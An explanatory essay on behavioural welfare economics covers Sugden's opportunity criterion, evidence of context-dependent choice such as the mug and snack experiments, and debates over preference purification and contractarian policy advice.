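# Judging welfare by opportunity when people's preferences are incoherent

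## What goes wrong when welfare is measured by choices that are inconsistent?

Welfare economics evaluates policies and institutions by how they affect the people who live under them. Most welfare economists count a person as better off when she gets more of what she prefers. The opportunity criterion instead rates economic arrangements by the range of options people are free to choose from, whatever they then pick. Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, proposed it in *The opportunity criterion* (2004) and defended it in the book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He wanted a new standard because of experimental evidence that people's choices often do not fit any stable set of preferences.

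### The usual standard

In economics, a preference is a comparison between options. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee prefers tea, whatever her reasons. Economists usually assume that each person has coherent preferences, meaning a ranking of options that is stable, consistent and unaffected by irrelevant features of how the options are presented. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water, wherever tea appears on the menu.

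Nobody can observe such a ranking directly, so economists infer it from people's actual choices and call the result a revealed preference. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had an orange at the same price, she reveals a preference for the apple. The inference is useful only if it holds on other occasions, so that today's purchase is some guide to what she would want tomorrow, or from a different shelf.

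The preference-satisfaction approach uses this ranking to measure welfare. By this measure, if a commuter would pick a tram over a bus, replacing the bus with a tram at the same fare makes her better off. City planners can reach that conclusion without a theory of what a good life contains. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe this as standard practice in neoclassical economics, the mainstream approach that models people as consistent choosers.

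Pareto optimality extends the standard to several people. An arrangement is Pareto optimal when no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Suppose Anna owns a mug that she would sell for anything above $3, and Ben would pay up to $5 for it. Leaving the mug with Anna is not Pareto optimal, because both would prefer a sale at $4. After the sale, no further trade in the mug could help both. Much of the concept's appeal is that economists can apply it without weighing Anna's gain against Ben's.

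The example depends on Anna's $3 and Ben's $5 staying fixed. If Anna's figure rises to $7 for a reason unrelated to the mug, an economist can no longer say whether the sale was an improvement.

### Two experiments

The figure does move in something like this way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran a series of classroom markets to find out how ownership affects valuation, which they reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (1990). In one, they randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and stated whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from nothing to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and stated whether they would rather have a mug or each of the same sums in cash. Buyers stated whether they would pay each price for a mug.

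The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. The gap between sellers and choosers matters here because the two groups faced the same decision, described differently. Both could go home with a mug or a sum of money, and the sums were the same. A common explanation is that sellers think about losing a mug while choosers think about gaining one, and people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

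Each student answered in only one role, so no individual contradicted himself. We infer the inconsistency from random assignment, because groups drawn from the same pool should have had roughly the same taste for mugs. Some of the gap could be chance with only 77 people, but a repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, this time with price tags left on the mugs, gave $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

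Confusion about the rules does not explain this well either. In four related experiments, the students also traded tokens to which the experimenters had assigned a fixed cash value, and the number of trades was 91 per cent of what standard theory predicts. In the markets for mugs and similar goods, run under the same procedures and with real money at stake, it averaged 31 per cent. The gap between buyers and sellers also persisted when the students repeated the market four or five times, with no sign that they were learning to close it.

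The gap has practical consequences for anyone who measures welfare by preference satisfaction. In an invented example, a town can give 1,000 residents a mug each, at $5 a mug, and every resident responds like the median student. Asked as choosers, the residents value the mugs at $3,120 in total, which is less than the $5,000 cost, so an analyst comparing benefits with costs recommends against providing them. If the residents already own the mugs and the town could save $5,000 by taking them back, the residents, asked as sellers, value the mugs at $7,120, so the analyst again recommends keeping the status quo.

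Hunger can have an effect like that of ownership. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, approached employees at banks, insurance companies, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam and offered each a free snack, to arrive a week later at a stated time of day. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, the unhealthy ones chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. Half of the 200 participants chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Within each half, half were to receive the snack after lunch and half in the late afternoon. That made four groups of 50, and these are the numbers in each who picked an unhealthy snack:

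| | Snack arrives after lunch | Snack arrives in late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Chose after lunch | 13 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Chose in late afternoon | 22 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

The rows show that people wanted snacks that were more filling for the hungrier time of day, which is sensible planning. The problem appears in the columns, where people who chose while hungry took the unhealthy option more often than people who had just eaten, even though the snack was due at the same time the following week. As Infante and colleagues observe, everyone knows these snacks and knows that hunger comes and goes, so when people place an order is not a good reason for them to want something different a week later.

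A week later the experimenters returned, said nothing about the earlier choice, and let each person take any snack. Many people reversed their own earlier choice. Depending on the group, between 62 and 82 per cent of those who had ordered fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while at most 8 per cent of those who had ordered an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. About half of the participants had ordered an unhealthy snack in advance, but roughly five in six took one on the day.

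Both experiments are examples of context-dependent choice, in which people choose differently from the same options because of framing, timing, display or mood. They show that people's choices are inconsistent, but not which choice is right. It is hard to defend valuing the mug twice as highly just because the experimenter said "this is yours" rather than "you may have this". But as Infante and colleagues point out, that does not establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. There is no better reason to choose the midpoint of $5.12 than either of those values.

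The snack data are consistent with ranking either the apple or the chocolate bar higher. Most readers will think the apple is the right answer, but that is a judgement about health, and the economist set out to measure the eater's own ranking. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that the preferences that ought to count are those a person will have when the consequences arrive. By that standard the chocolate bar wins, because most people wanted it when the snack came. Yet Read and van Leeuwen also think that people who ordered fruit may have been trying to impose a better judgement on their future selves, and someone who agrees with that judgement will favour the fruit.

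### The cafeteria and the electricity bill

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003), in which the director of a hypothetical company cafeteria discovers that the order in which she sets out the food affects what customers take. She has to choose some order, and she can't stay neutral by giving people what they would choose anyway, because what they would choose depends on the order. Thaler and Sunstein use the case to argue that some paternalism is unavoidable, but the circularity is a problem for anyone who wants to infer welfare from choices, paternalist or not.

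The cafeteria is a thought experiment. *Choice Architecture*, by Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, calls a later version set in schools hypothetical, and the detail that children eat more from either end of the line than from the middle is part of the hypothetical. For real behaviour of the same kind, Thaler and Sunstein use American workplace pensions. In one study they cite, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employees had to opt out instead of sign up. The plan was available to every employee under both rules. Some of those who failed to sign up may have lost the form, so part of the difference is probably due to inertia and not a change in what people wanted. Either way, an economist who took enrolment as a revealed preference would reach different conclusions about the same workforce depending on the enrolment rule.

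Some odd choices are easier to judge. Electricity is the same whoever supplies it, so for a household that uses a given amount, suppliers differ only in what they charge. Wilson and Waddams Price, in *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, studied British households that had changed supplier purely to save money. Together, these households captured less than half of the available savings, which could reflect the trouble of searching through tariffs. But that trouble cannot explain why at least 17 per cent ended up worse off than if they had not switched. Wilson and Waddams Price also rule out the possibility that these households had misjudged how much electricity they would use.

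It seems safe to call this a mistake. Infante and colleagues agree, but explain why the case is special. Tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of anyone's perceptions, and it is uncontroversial that consumers would rather pay less for the same thing, so an observer can see the error by comparing the choice with the ranking. For a mug against $5, or an apple against a Mars bar, the only ranking that could count is the chooser's own, and that ranking shifts. The tariff case therefore supports the limited claim that some choices are errors by the chooser's own standards, but it gives no method for finding the errors in the other cases.

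### Three responses

One response, called preference purification, is to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and use that as the standard of her welfare. A second is to set choices aside and measure happiness, usually by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. The third, Sugden's, is to judge arrangements by the opportunities people have, without assuming what people will want to do with them.

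According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, close to 90 per cent of its member states collect data on life satisfaction. Measuring happiness this way avoids relying on inconsistent choices, like those over the mugs and the snacks, because it asks people how their lives feel to them. But their answers are judgements, which can also depend on context.

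Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, named one such effect the "focusing illusion". When people judge a whole while attending to one part of it, they give that part too much weight. They cite a study in which researchers asked college students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was .12 when the happiness question came first and .66 when the dating question came first. Students who had just thought about their love lives seem to have judged their whole lives by them. An economist who wanted to know how much dating contributes to happiness would get two very different answers, with no better basis for choosing between them than in the case of the mug.

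Researchers disagree about how far this undermines happiness surveys. Schwarz and Strack argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that such reports reflect no stable inner state and that people put them together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Replication Index, a blog that re-examines psychological research, calls the evidence for their claims weak and biased. Schkade and Kahneman's main study gives Schwarz and Strack's view only mixed support. They surveyed 1,993 students in California and the Midwest and told half of them that the subject was the effect of climate on well-being. The reminder did not work, and they concluded that people do not think about climate when rating their lives, even after a mild prompt.

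The illusion in that study appeared in students' predictions. Students in both regions expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California, by about 0.6 points on a scale from −5 to +5, although Californians and Midwesterners rated their own lives the same. So the surveys may depend less on context than Schwarz and Strack argue, but they still depend on it enough that switching to them doesn't remove the original difficulty. If people misjudge how satisfied they would be in another place, that is also a reason to be cautious about inferring welfare from their decision to move there.

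Sugden began working towards the third response around 2000. In a 2019 overview article that shares its title with the book, he recalls looking for a form of normative economics, the kind that makes recommendations, that was compatible with the behavioural findings. Because people often seemed to lack coherent preferences, he decided to see how much he could do without the concept of preference. An economist taking this approach need not settle whether the mug is worth $7.12 or $3.12 to the student, and need only ask whether she is free to keep it and free to sell it at a price someone else is willing to pay. Sugden admits that the approach has "remained a minority taste" among economists, and says this has not surprised him.

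## Can inconsistent preferences be corrected and then satisfied?

Preference purification keeps preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare but corrects the preferences first. It assumes that consistent preferences, called latent preferences, underlie people's error-prone choices. According to Infante and colleagues, many prominent behavioural economists take this approach to welfare.

Correcting inconsistent preferences is appealing partly because correcting a mistake seems less intrusive than overruling a wish. A parent who refuses a two-year-old more chocolate is overruling her, since she is not mistaken about wanting it. An economist who corrects an adult's error can claim to be helping him get what he already wants. That claim holds only if he already wants something, independently of what he picks in a particular setting.

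### How economists purify preferences

Thaler and Sunstein give the least formal version in *Nudge* (2008). They aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but hold that people often choose worse than they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues read these two statements together as a standard of welfare. On their reading, the planner starts from a person's actual choice, asks which of the four shortcomings affected it, and tries to give her what she would have chosen without them.

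Thaler and Sunstein do not explain how to find out what the imagined person would choose. They also need the answer to be the same in every context. If an error-free customer would still take whatever was at the front of the cafeteria counter, the director could not use that customer's choices to decide what to put there.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel stay closer to actual choices. They describe each choice by the objects on offer and by "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the layout of a counter. These conditions may affect behaviour, but the economist regards them as irrelevant to welfare. Bernheim and Rangel discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, perhaps through a lapse of memory or attention. Among the remaining choices, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses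 the second when the first is available. If she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, they leave the two unranked.

Bernheim illustrates the method with an example that Sugden retells in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, his contribution to a 2021 symposium on the book. Norma knows that a yellow box contains pears and a red box contains apples, but she then misremembers, thinks the yellow box contains bananas, and chooses it. She would have taken the red box if she had looked inside, so Bernheim and Rangel discard her choice of the yellow box and conclude that the red one is better for her. In the snack experiment, the office workers knew what an apple and a chocolate bar were, whether or not they were hungry. There is no obvious reason to discard either choice, so the method would leave the two snacks unranked.

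Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) correct the utilities estimated from people's choices instead of discarding choices. In their typical case, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but her answers do not fit expected utility theory, which Bleichrodt and his co-authors regard as the right theory of choice under risk. Under that theory, a person assigns each outcome a utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total.

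They first fit a different model, prospect theory, to the patient's answers. Prospect theory replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*) and has a parameter for how much more people care about losses than about gains. They treat both features as biases, so they set *w*(*p*) equal to *p*, remove the extra weight on losses, and keep the estimated utilities. The doctor then picks the treatment that does best on the corrected figures.

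### Correcting a choice between lotteries

The Allais paradox, a puzzle about risk, illustrates what this correction involves. In the version Infante and colleagues discuss, a person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. One ticket drawn from 100 determines the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
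| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble the person picks, so under expected utility theory they cannot affect the choice. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so a consistent person picks either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4. The theory gives no reason to favour one of these combinations over the other.

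Prospect theory can accommodate the usual answer because the step from a 99 per cent chance to certainty feels bigger than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. This requires *w*(1) − *w*(0.99) to be sufficiently larger than *w*(0.11) − *w*(0.10). In an invented example, winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $500,000 a utility of 1, and winning $2,500,000 a utility of 1.3. The weights are *w*(0.10) = 0.19, *w*(0.11) = 0.20, *w*(0.99) = 0.91 and *w*(1) = 1.

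Gamble 1 is then worth 1. Gamble 2 is worth 0.19 × 1.3 for the large prize plus (0.91 − 0.19) × 1 for the smaller one, or about 0.97. Gamble 3 is worth 0.20 and Gamble 4 about 0.25, so the model reproduces the usual choices. Replacing the weights with the true probabilities leaves Gamble 1 at 1 but raises Gamble 2 to 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.02. Gamble 4 still beats Gamble 3, by 0.13 to 0.11. The analyst therefore concludes that taking the certain $500,000 was the mistake.

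It is hard to say what mistake the person made. She knew all the probabilities, because the question stated them. If asked the chance of an outcome listed at 1 per cent, she would have said 1 per cent. As Infante and colleagues put it, she chose as if she held false beliefs about the probabilities, but that does not show that she held any.

Leonard Savage, who developed a leading version of expected utility theory, made the usual choices when he first saw the problem. He then laid the gambles out by ticket, as in the table, and asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error. With the invented numbers above, the statistical method would have changed his choice of Gamble 1 instead. Either change makes the choices consistent, and Infante and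 colleagues see no reason to think that Savage's reflection leads to the only correct one.

Bleichrodt and his co-authors acknowledge that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial. They defend the method partly as the best available when a doctor must act on rough data. Infante and colleagues accept that defence. They compare the doctor to an economist mapping unemployment who has to assign one home address to a person who has two. The doctor can make a patient's answers consistent to reach a decision without claiming to have found out what the patient really wanted, just as the economist can choose an address without claiming to have discovered where the person really lives.

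### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues make a similar objection to purification in general. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Purification counts a context-dependent choice as an error when it differs from what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly.
2. This gives a usable standard of welfare only if correct reasoning would lead her to the same ranking of the options in every context.
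3. Nobody has described a way of reasoning that would do this, and psychologists can explain context-dependent choice without assuming that people are capable of it.
4. On a plausible account of reasoning, a person can make no errors and still have no ranking of some options.
5. Economists therefore have no general reason to assume that latent preferences exist, and a context-dependent choice is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

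In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call the capacity for reasoning that purification assumes the "inner rational agent". In this model, a consistent reasoner sits inside a psychological shell that gives it faulty information and carries out its decisions badly. They make clear that no economist believes this literally, but they complain that purifiers treat ordinary people as defective versions of the perfectly rational person in economics textbooks, whom Thaler and Sunstein call an "Econ".

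A prominent shop display, for example, draws attention to some features of a product, and shoppers give those features more weight. Calling one distribution of attention correct would add nothing to this psychological explanation. On its own, this is a weak objection, because a psychologist could also explain why a tired shopper added up a bill wrongly without mentioning the right total, and the shopper's sum would still be wrong. But the right total doesn't depend on the shopper, whereas purifiers have to find the right answer in the shopper's own mind.

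One candidate for the inner agent is "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists contrast with the fast, automatic "System 1". Infante and colleagues doubt that System 2 can be this agent. The automatic processes evolved first, and the reflective ones may have developed to help with problems the older ones could not handle. If so, there is no reason to expect reflection alone to produce complete and consistent preferences. Kahneman, who organised his 2011 survey of the field around the two systems, had argued in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

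### SuperReasoner and the cake

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that someone could reason perfectly and still lack a ranking of the options. Joe, an ordinary man, takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is more prominent on the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe without the shortcomings that Thaler and Sunstein list. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows every published fact, but he still has Joe's tastes and feelings. The thought experiment asks whether the position of the cake would affect him.

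His powers help only if there is something left to find out or calculate. He already knows how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could combine health and enjoyment into a single score if there were a formula for doing so, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument in economics or the theory of rational choice that there is one. Suppose, then, that his reasons do not settle which item to choose. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the item at the front. He has the self-control to resist it but no reason to, because he has not concluded that the other item is better. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following his inclination, so the position of the cake could affect his choice too.

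A defender of purification could insist that a truly rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner, Joe's imaginary double, could meet that demand by choosing a ranking arbitrarily and sticking to it. But that ranking would not help the cafeteria director find out what Joe prefers.

The thought experiment assumes that Joe's reasons don't settle the choice between cake and fruit, but sometimes they would. If Joe had a dangerous nut allergy and the cake contained nuts, SuperReasoner would choose the fruit wherever it was placed. So purifiers can't assume that every choice has a right answer by the chooser's own standards, but they can still argue that a particular choice does.

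### Can Joe's regret settle it?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this kind of argument in a published comment on the critique. He thinks preferences are evidence of what is good for a person, and better evidence once the economist has removed mistakes and distortions, but he does not think welfare consists in satisfying them. In the version of the case that Infante and colleagues report, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and therefore that Joe really prefers the fruit. A friend who knew Joe well might reason the same way without any theory of an inner agent, and Joe could confirm or dispute the conclusion.

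Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to Joe's story. Their Joe consistently says that health, appearance and small pleasures all matter to him. He admires people who keep their resolutions but thinks that one can keep them too rigidly. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. If he were hungry in the cafeteria and could see the cake, he would regret having brought only enough money for fruit. Hausman relies on Joe's judgment at the mirror to infer what Joe wants. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

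Which side is right seems to depend on the facts about Joe. If he also wished, while eating the cake, that he were not eating it, Hausman's reading would be much more convincing. Regret he feels only in front of the mirror is weak evidence, because it too is a judgement made in a particular context.

Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. But it is hard to decide which presentation is unbiased. Researchers can ask someone to choose between two options, or ask her to put a money value on each and see which is higher. Both methods seem unbiased, yet for some pairs of options they give systematically different rankings, a finding known as preference reversal.

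### Reasoning from present concerns

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) agrees that latent preferences are implausible as actual states of mind. If they were actual states of mind, everyone who chose inconsistently would be acting against their own better judgement at the time, and people who choose Gambles 1 and 4 do not seem weak-willed. But Thoma thinks purely hypothetical preferences are no better. A person who knew everything might lose all interest in reading, and that would be no reason to close the library to someone who wants to learn.

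Her solution starts from what people care about now. It defines their latent preferences as the ones they would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning that left their fundamental concerns unchanged. People can make mistakes about how to get what they care about, and an economist can correct those mistakes without telling them what to care about. This answers the objection that purification imposes an outsider's values, and it does not require anyone to have the purified preferences already.

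Sugden replies that this only moves the inconsistency from a person's preferences to the concerns behind them. Her sense of what matters to her may respond to momentary cues just as her choice of snack does, and changes in her concerns may explain changes in her choices. He quotes Kahneman's remark that nothing in life is as important as you think it is while you are thinking about it. If someone's concerns shift between the mirror and the counter, ideal reasoning from them will lead to different conclusions. Sugden does not show that everyone's deepest concerns are this unstable, but Thoma's proposal yields a single ranking only for people whose concerns are stable and definite enough to determine one.

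Another defence replaces the reasoning process with what philosophers call structural rationality, which depends only on whether a person's attitudes fit together, not on how she came to have them. Her purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes were made coherent with as little change as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to choose the cake. His attitudes conflict, and changing his intention to choose the cake removes the conflict. This defence does not depend on there being a rational Joe hidden inside the real one, so the charge of bad psychology no longer applies.

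But Joe could become coherent just as easily by giving up the intention to stay healthy. If both changes are equally small, coherence gives no reason to choose the fruit. A defender can use outside evidence to choose between them, such as the general truth that health is good for people. This is consistent with Hausman's view, which treats preferences only as evidence. It would be harder for Thaler and Sunstein, because they promise to make people better off by those people's own judgement.

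Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, turns this difficulty into an argument against purification. She grants, for the sake of argument, that people ought to have consistent preferences. Imagine someone comparing three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | small | medium | close |
| Flat D | medium | short | far |
| Flat E | large | long | medium distance |

A woman choosing a flat prefers D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because E is larger and closer to nature. But she prefers C to E because E has a longer commute than C and is farther from nature. Her preferences form a cycle, so an estate agent who charged a fee each time she changed her mind could keep collecting it. Thoma thinks this gives her a reason to settle on one consistent ranking. But nothing she cares about determines which ranking it should be, because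 she has never decided how much commuting a larger flat is worth. Even if she ought to have a precise ranking, it doesn't follow that an economist can already use one to measure her welfare.

Vague wishes can have the same effect. Someone wants a tasteful flat, but replacing a single ornate door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. So in a series of flats that runs from the tackiest to the most tasteful by such small changes, she is indifferent between each flat and the next, yet she clearly prefers the last to the first. To be consistent she would have to draw a line somewhere, and the idea of tastefulness does not determine where.

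Infante and colleagues are less willing to grant that people must rank everything. A person who never swaps what she has for anything else is also safe from the estate agent, even though what she ends up with depends entirely on what she started with. So people can avoid losing money without having a complete ranking. Thoma does not need to settle this disagreement, since her argument works even if rationality is as demanding as the purifiers think.

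She sees two honest ways forward. Economists can accept that some options have no ranking, as Bernheim and Rangel do. Or they can fill the gaps with other values, such as health, if they do so openly and under democratic control, though this changes what they are measuring.

### One investment described in two ways

In the 2021 symposium, Bernheim defended his approach by saying that he counts only errors of fact or logic as mistakes and does not question people's judgements about what they value. Sugden accepts much of this defence. He agrees that leaving contradictory choices unranked does not involve an inner rational agent, and he admits that his book was unfair to call that part of the method "rather unhelpful". He also does not object to the verdict about the fruit boxes. But he objects to how Bernheim decides which choices to discard, and he uses one of Bernheim's experiments to explain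 why.

Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi wanted to know whether people who do not understand compound interest make poor investment decisions. In the experiment, as Sugden describes it, participants put present values on pairs of investments that would pay the same amount at the same time. In each pair, one description stated the eventual payout, while the other gave the sum invested and the rate of return, with the compounded returns due at the end.

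To use invented figures, suppose Norma says that a payment of $201 in twelve years is worth $120 to her today, but that $100 invested at 6 per cent a year for twelve years is worth only $103. Her valuations are inconsistent because the investment would also grow to about $201. She may have added $6 a year without compounding, and so expected $172. If she discounted $172 at the same rate as the $201, it would be worth about $103 to her today.

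Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi treat the valuation based on the final payout as the correct one if the person has shown that she misunderstands compound interest. She is liable to misjudge an investment described by its rate of return, but her misunderstanding gives no reason to doubt her valuation when the description states the payout. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's method to financial decisions by discarding the choice that rests on a misunderstanding and keeping the other.

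Sugden replies that the final payout and the rate of return are two ways of summarising the same flow of money. Investment firms use both in their advertising. He compares them to two languages, with the rules of compound interest used to translate between them. Being unable to translate does not make what someone says in either language false. Bernheim and his colleagues assume that Norma first works out how much she will receive and then discounts it to the present. Sugden thinks it implausible that a person without financial training arrives at a figure this way. She may have no belief about the payout, in which case there is no false belief to correct. He objects that the researchers tested her knowledge of a mathematical method and inferred a mistake in her everyday decisions, which he calls "rationalistic elitism".

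Bernheim's side has a good reason to favour the description in dollars, since Norma will be able to spend $201 but not 6 per cent. But $120 may still be the wrong valuation, because the large figure may have impressed her too much. Asking Norma what she expects to receive at 6 per cent would help. If she says $172 and lowers her valuation for that reason, she has made the same kind of mistake as with the yellow box, and telling her the true figure corrects it. If she has no figure in mind, or keeps both valuations after learning that the payouts are equal, Sugden's objection still applies.

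### An impossibility result

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describe the conflict between these positions in terms of four axioms. They distinguish behavioural preferences, which appear in what people do, from normative preferences, which are the ones that count for welfare. In rough terms, the axioms are:

- Normative individualism: the individual's own normative preferences are the standard of her welfare.
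- Behavioural context-independence: the preferences in her behaviour do not vary with context.
- Normative context-independence: the preferences that count for her welfare do not vary with context.
- Consumer sovereignty: the preferences in her behaviour are the ones that count for her welfare.

All four axioms can be true together if behaviour is consistent. The experiments with mugs and snacks are evidence against behavioural context-independence, and without it the last two axioms conflict. If the preferences that count are the ones people act on, they vary with context whenever behaviour does. An economist then has to give up either a stable standard of welfare or the link between that standard and what people choose.

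Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use this choice to sort the approaches. Purification needs normative context-independence, and they argue that there is limited justification for that axiom when behaviour depends on context. The subtitle of Sugden's 2004 paper, *Consumer Sovereignty Without the Assumption of Coherent Preferences*, suggests that consumer sovereignty is the axiom he would rather keep. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev refer to an impossibility result in their subtitle, but they conclude only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones "might be impossible", which leaves room for purification in particular cases.

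### Mistakes that remain

The clearest of those cases involve false beliefs about what an option is or what it will lead to. Norma wanted the contents of one box but picked another because she had forgotten what was in it. A household that switches to a more expensive electricity tariff to save money makes the same kind of error. In both cases, the economist can state the fact that the person got wrong and reasonably expect her to change her mind on learning it. The economist can make either correction without taking a view on how she should weigh health against pleasure or space against commuting.

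Some failures of self-control may belong here too. Thoma finds it implausible that people who choose inconsistently are always acting against their own better judgement. Sugden agrees, but makes an exception for failures of self-control. The exception covers a smoker who wants to stop even as he lights a cigarette, but not everyone who regrets a choice afterwards.

Inconsistency alone does not show that a person has made an error. The person who values a mug more once she owns it, the office worker who orders crisps when hungry, and the gambler who wants the certain prize may have all the facts and still choose differently in another setting. An economist can recommend fruit over crisps because it is healthier, but Thoma argues that when a person's own concerns are compatible with either choice, this recommendation rests partly on the value the economist places on health.

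## Who is economic advice for: a planner or the citizens?

Academic economics papers often include a section on policy implications, according to a review of *The Community of Advantage* on the economics website Econlib. An economist may recommend a tax or a rule there without saying who should adopt it. In *The behavioural economist and the social planner*, Sugden (2013) asked who such advice is addressed to. The answer affects what counts as good advice, particularly whether an economist can recommend overruling people for their own good.

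### What a planner wants to know

Economists mostly write as if they were advising a social planner, an imaginary official who wants to maximise social welfare and has the power to do it. The American economist James Buchanan called this figure a benevolent despot. Philosophers sometimes imagine an assembly that debates what is good for people, all things considered. Sugden objects to both because each looks for an impartial verdict, a "view from nowhere", which need not match what any actual person thinks is good for her.

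The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explicitly take the planner's side. They want to judge legal rules only by their effects on people's welfare (van Emmerick and Dold 2022, *Opportunity, not Welfare*). In one of their examples, drivers can injure pedestrians but never the reverse. The law can make drivers pay for every accident, or only for those they cause by negligence. The analyst adds the cost of accidents to the cost of drivers' precautions under each rule and recommends the rule with the lower total. If that is the negligence rule, pedestrians bear the cost of accidents in which no driver was negligent, and the analyst does not need to ask whether they accept this.

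Sugden's alternative is contractarian. He imagines advising citizens who are looking for agreements that would benefit all of them. To justify a proposal, the adviser has to show each citizen that she has reason to accept it because it serves her interests as she sees them, rather than show that it is good overall.

Suppose an economist thinks that Maria drinks too much cola. He can tell a planner that a ban would be good for Maria even though she opposes it. He can also tell Maria that cola is bad for her, but he cannot recommend the ban to her as serving her interests as she sees them. Sugden objects that paternalistic proposals are "not properly addressed", meaning that someone who wants to stop Maria from drinking cola should be talking to her.

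### Sharing the cost of a street lamp

In an 1896 work on taxation, which Buchanan later translated into English, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made an early case against advising a benevolent despot. His argument concerns public goods, such as street lighting, which benefit everyone nearby. As Sugden describes the principle, a government should supply a public good only as far as its beneficiaries are willing to share the cost, and they should then pay their shares. Wicksell and Buchanan therefore treat what to build and who pays as one decision.

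Imagine three neighbours considering a $90 lamp for their lane. They would pay at most $50, $30 and $20 for it, respectively.

| | Would pay | Equal share | Gain or loss | Proportional share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | $50 | $30 | +$20 | $45 | +$5 |
| Second neighbour | $30 | $30 | 0 | $27 | +$3 |
| Third neighbour | $20 | $30 | −$10 | $18 | +$2 |

Together they value the lamp at $100, which is $10 more than it costs. A planner who compares totals can approve it however they split the bill, because the net gain is always $10. With equal shares, though, the third neighbour pays $30 for something worth $20 to her. An adviser can't justify that to her by pointing out that the first neighbour gains $20. If each pays 90 per cent of what the lamp is worth to her, all three gain, and the adviser can recommend the lamp to each of them. If it cost $110, no division of the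 bill could benefit all three, and the planner would reject it too.

Reaching agreement is harder than it looks in the table. The third neighbour could claim that the lamp is worth only $12 to her, and a proportional scheme would then charge her less than $12 instead of $18. If all three try this, their stated values may add up to less than $90 and they will get no lamp. She may also offer only $20 because she is poor, and the agreement would do little to change her poverty. Her answer may depend on context too, since she might agree to pay $18 on a dark December evening and refuse in June. Sugden wants to keep the idea of mutual advantage without relying on fixed valuations.

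### Buchanan's sovereign citizens

Buchanan applied Wicksell's reasoning to collective decisions in general. In 1954 he criticised Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining individual rankings into a ranking for society can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. One condition is that society's ranking must be as consistent as economists expect an individual's to be. Buchanan saw no reason to expect this, because a group has no mind of its own. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock described collective choice as a many-person version of market exchange, in which everyone stands to gain. Sugden thinks they went too far in suggesting that markets work as if everyone had a veto, since a trade between two people can change the prices others face.

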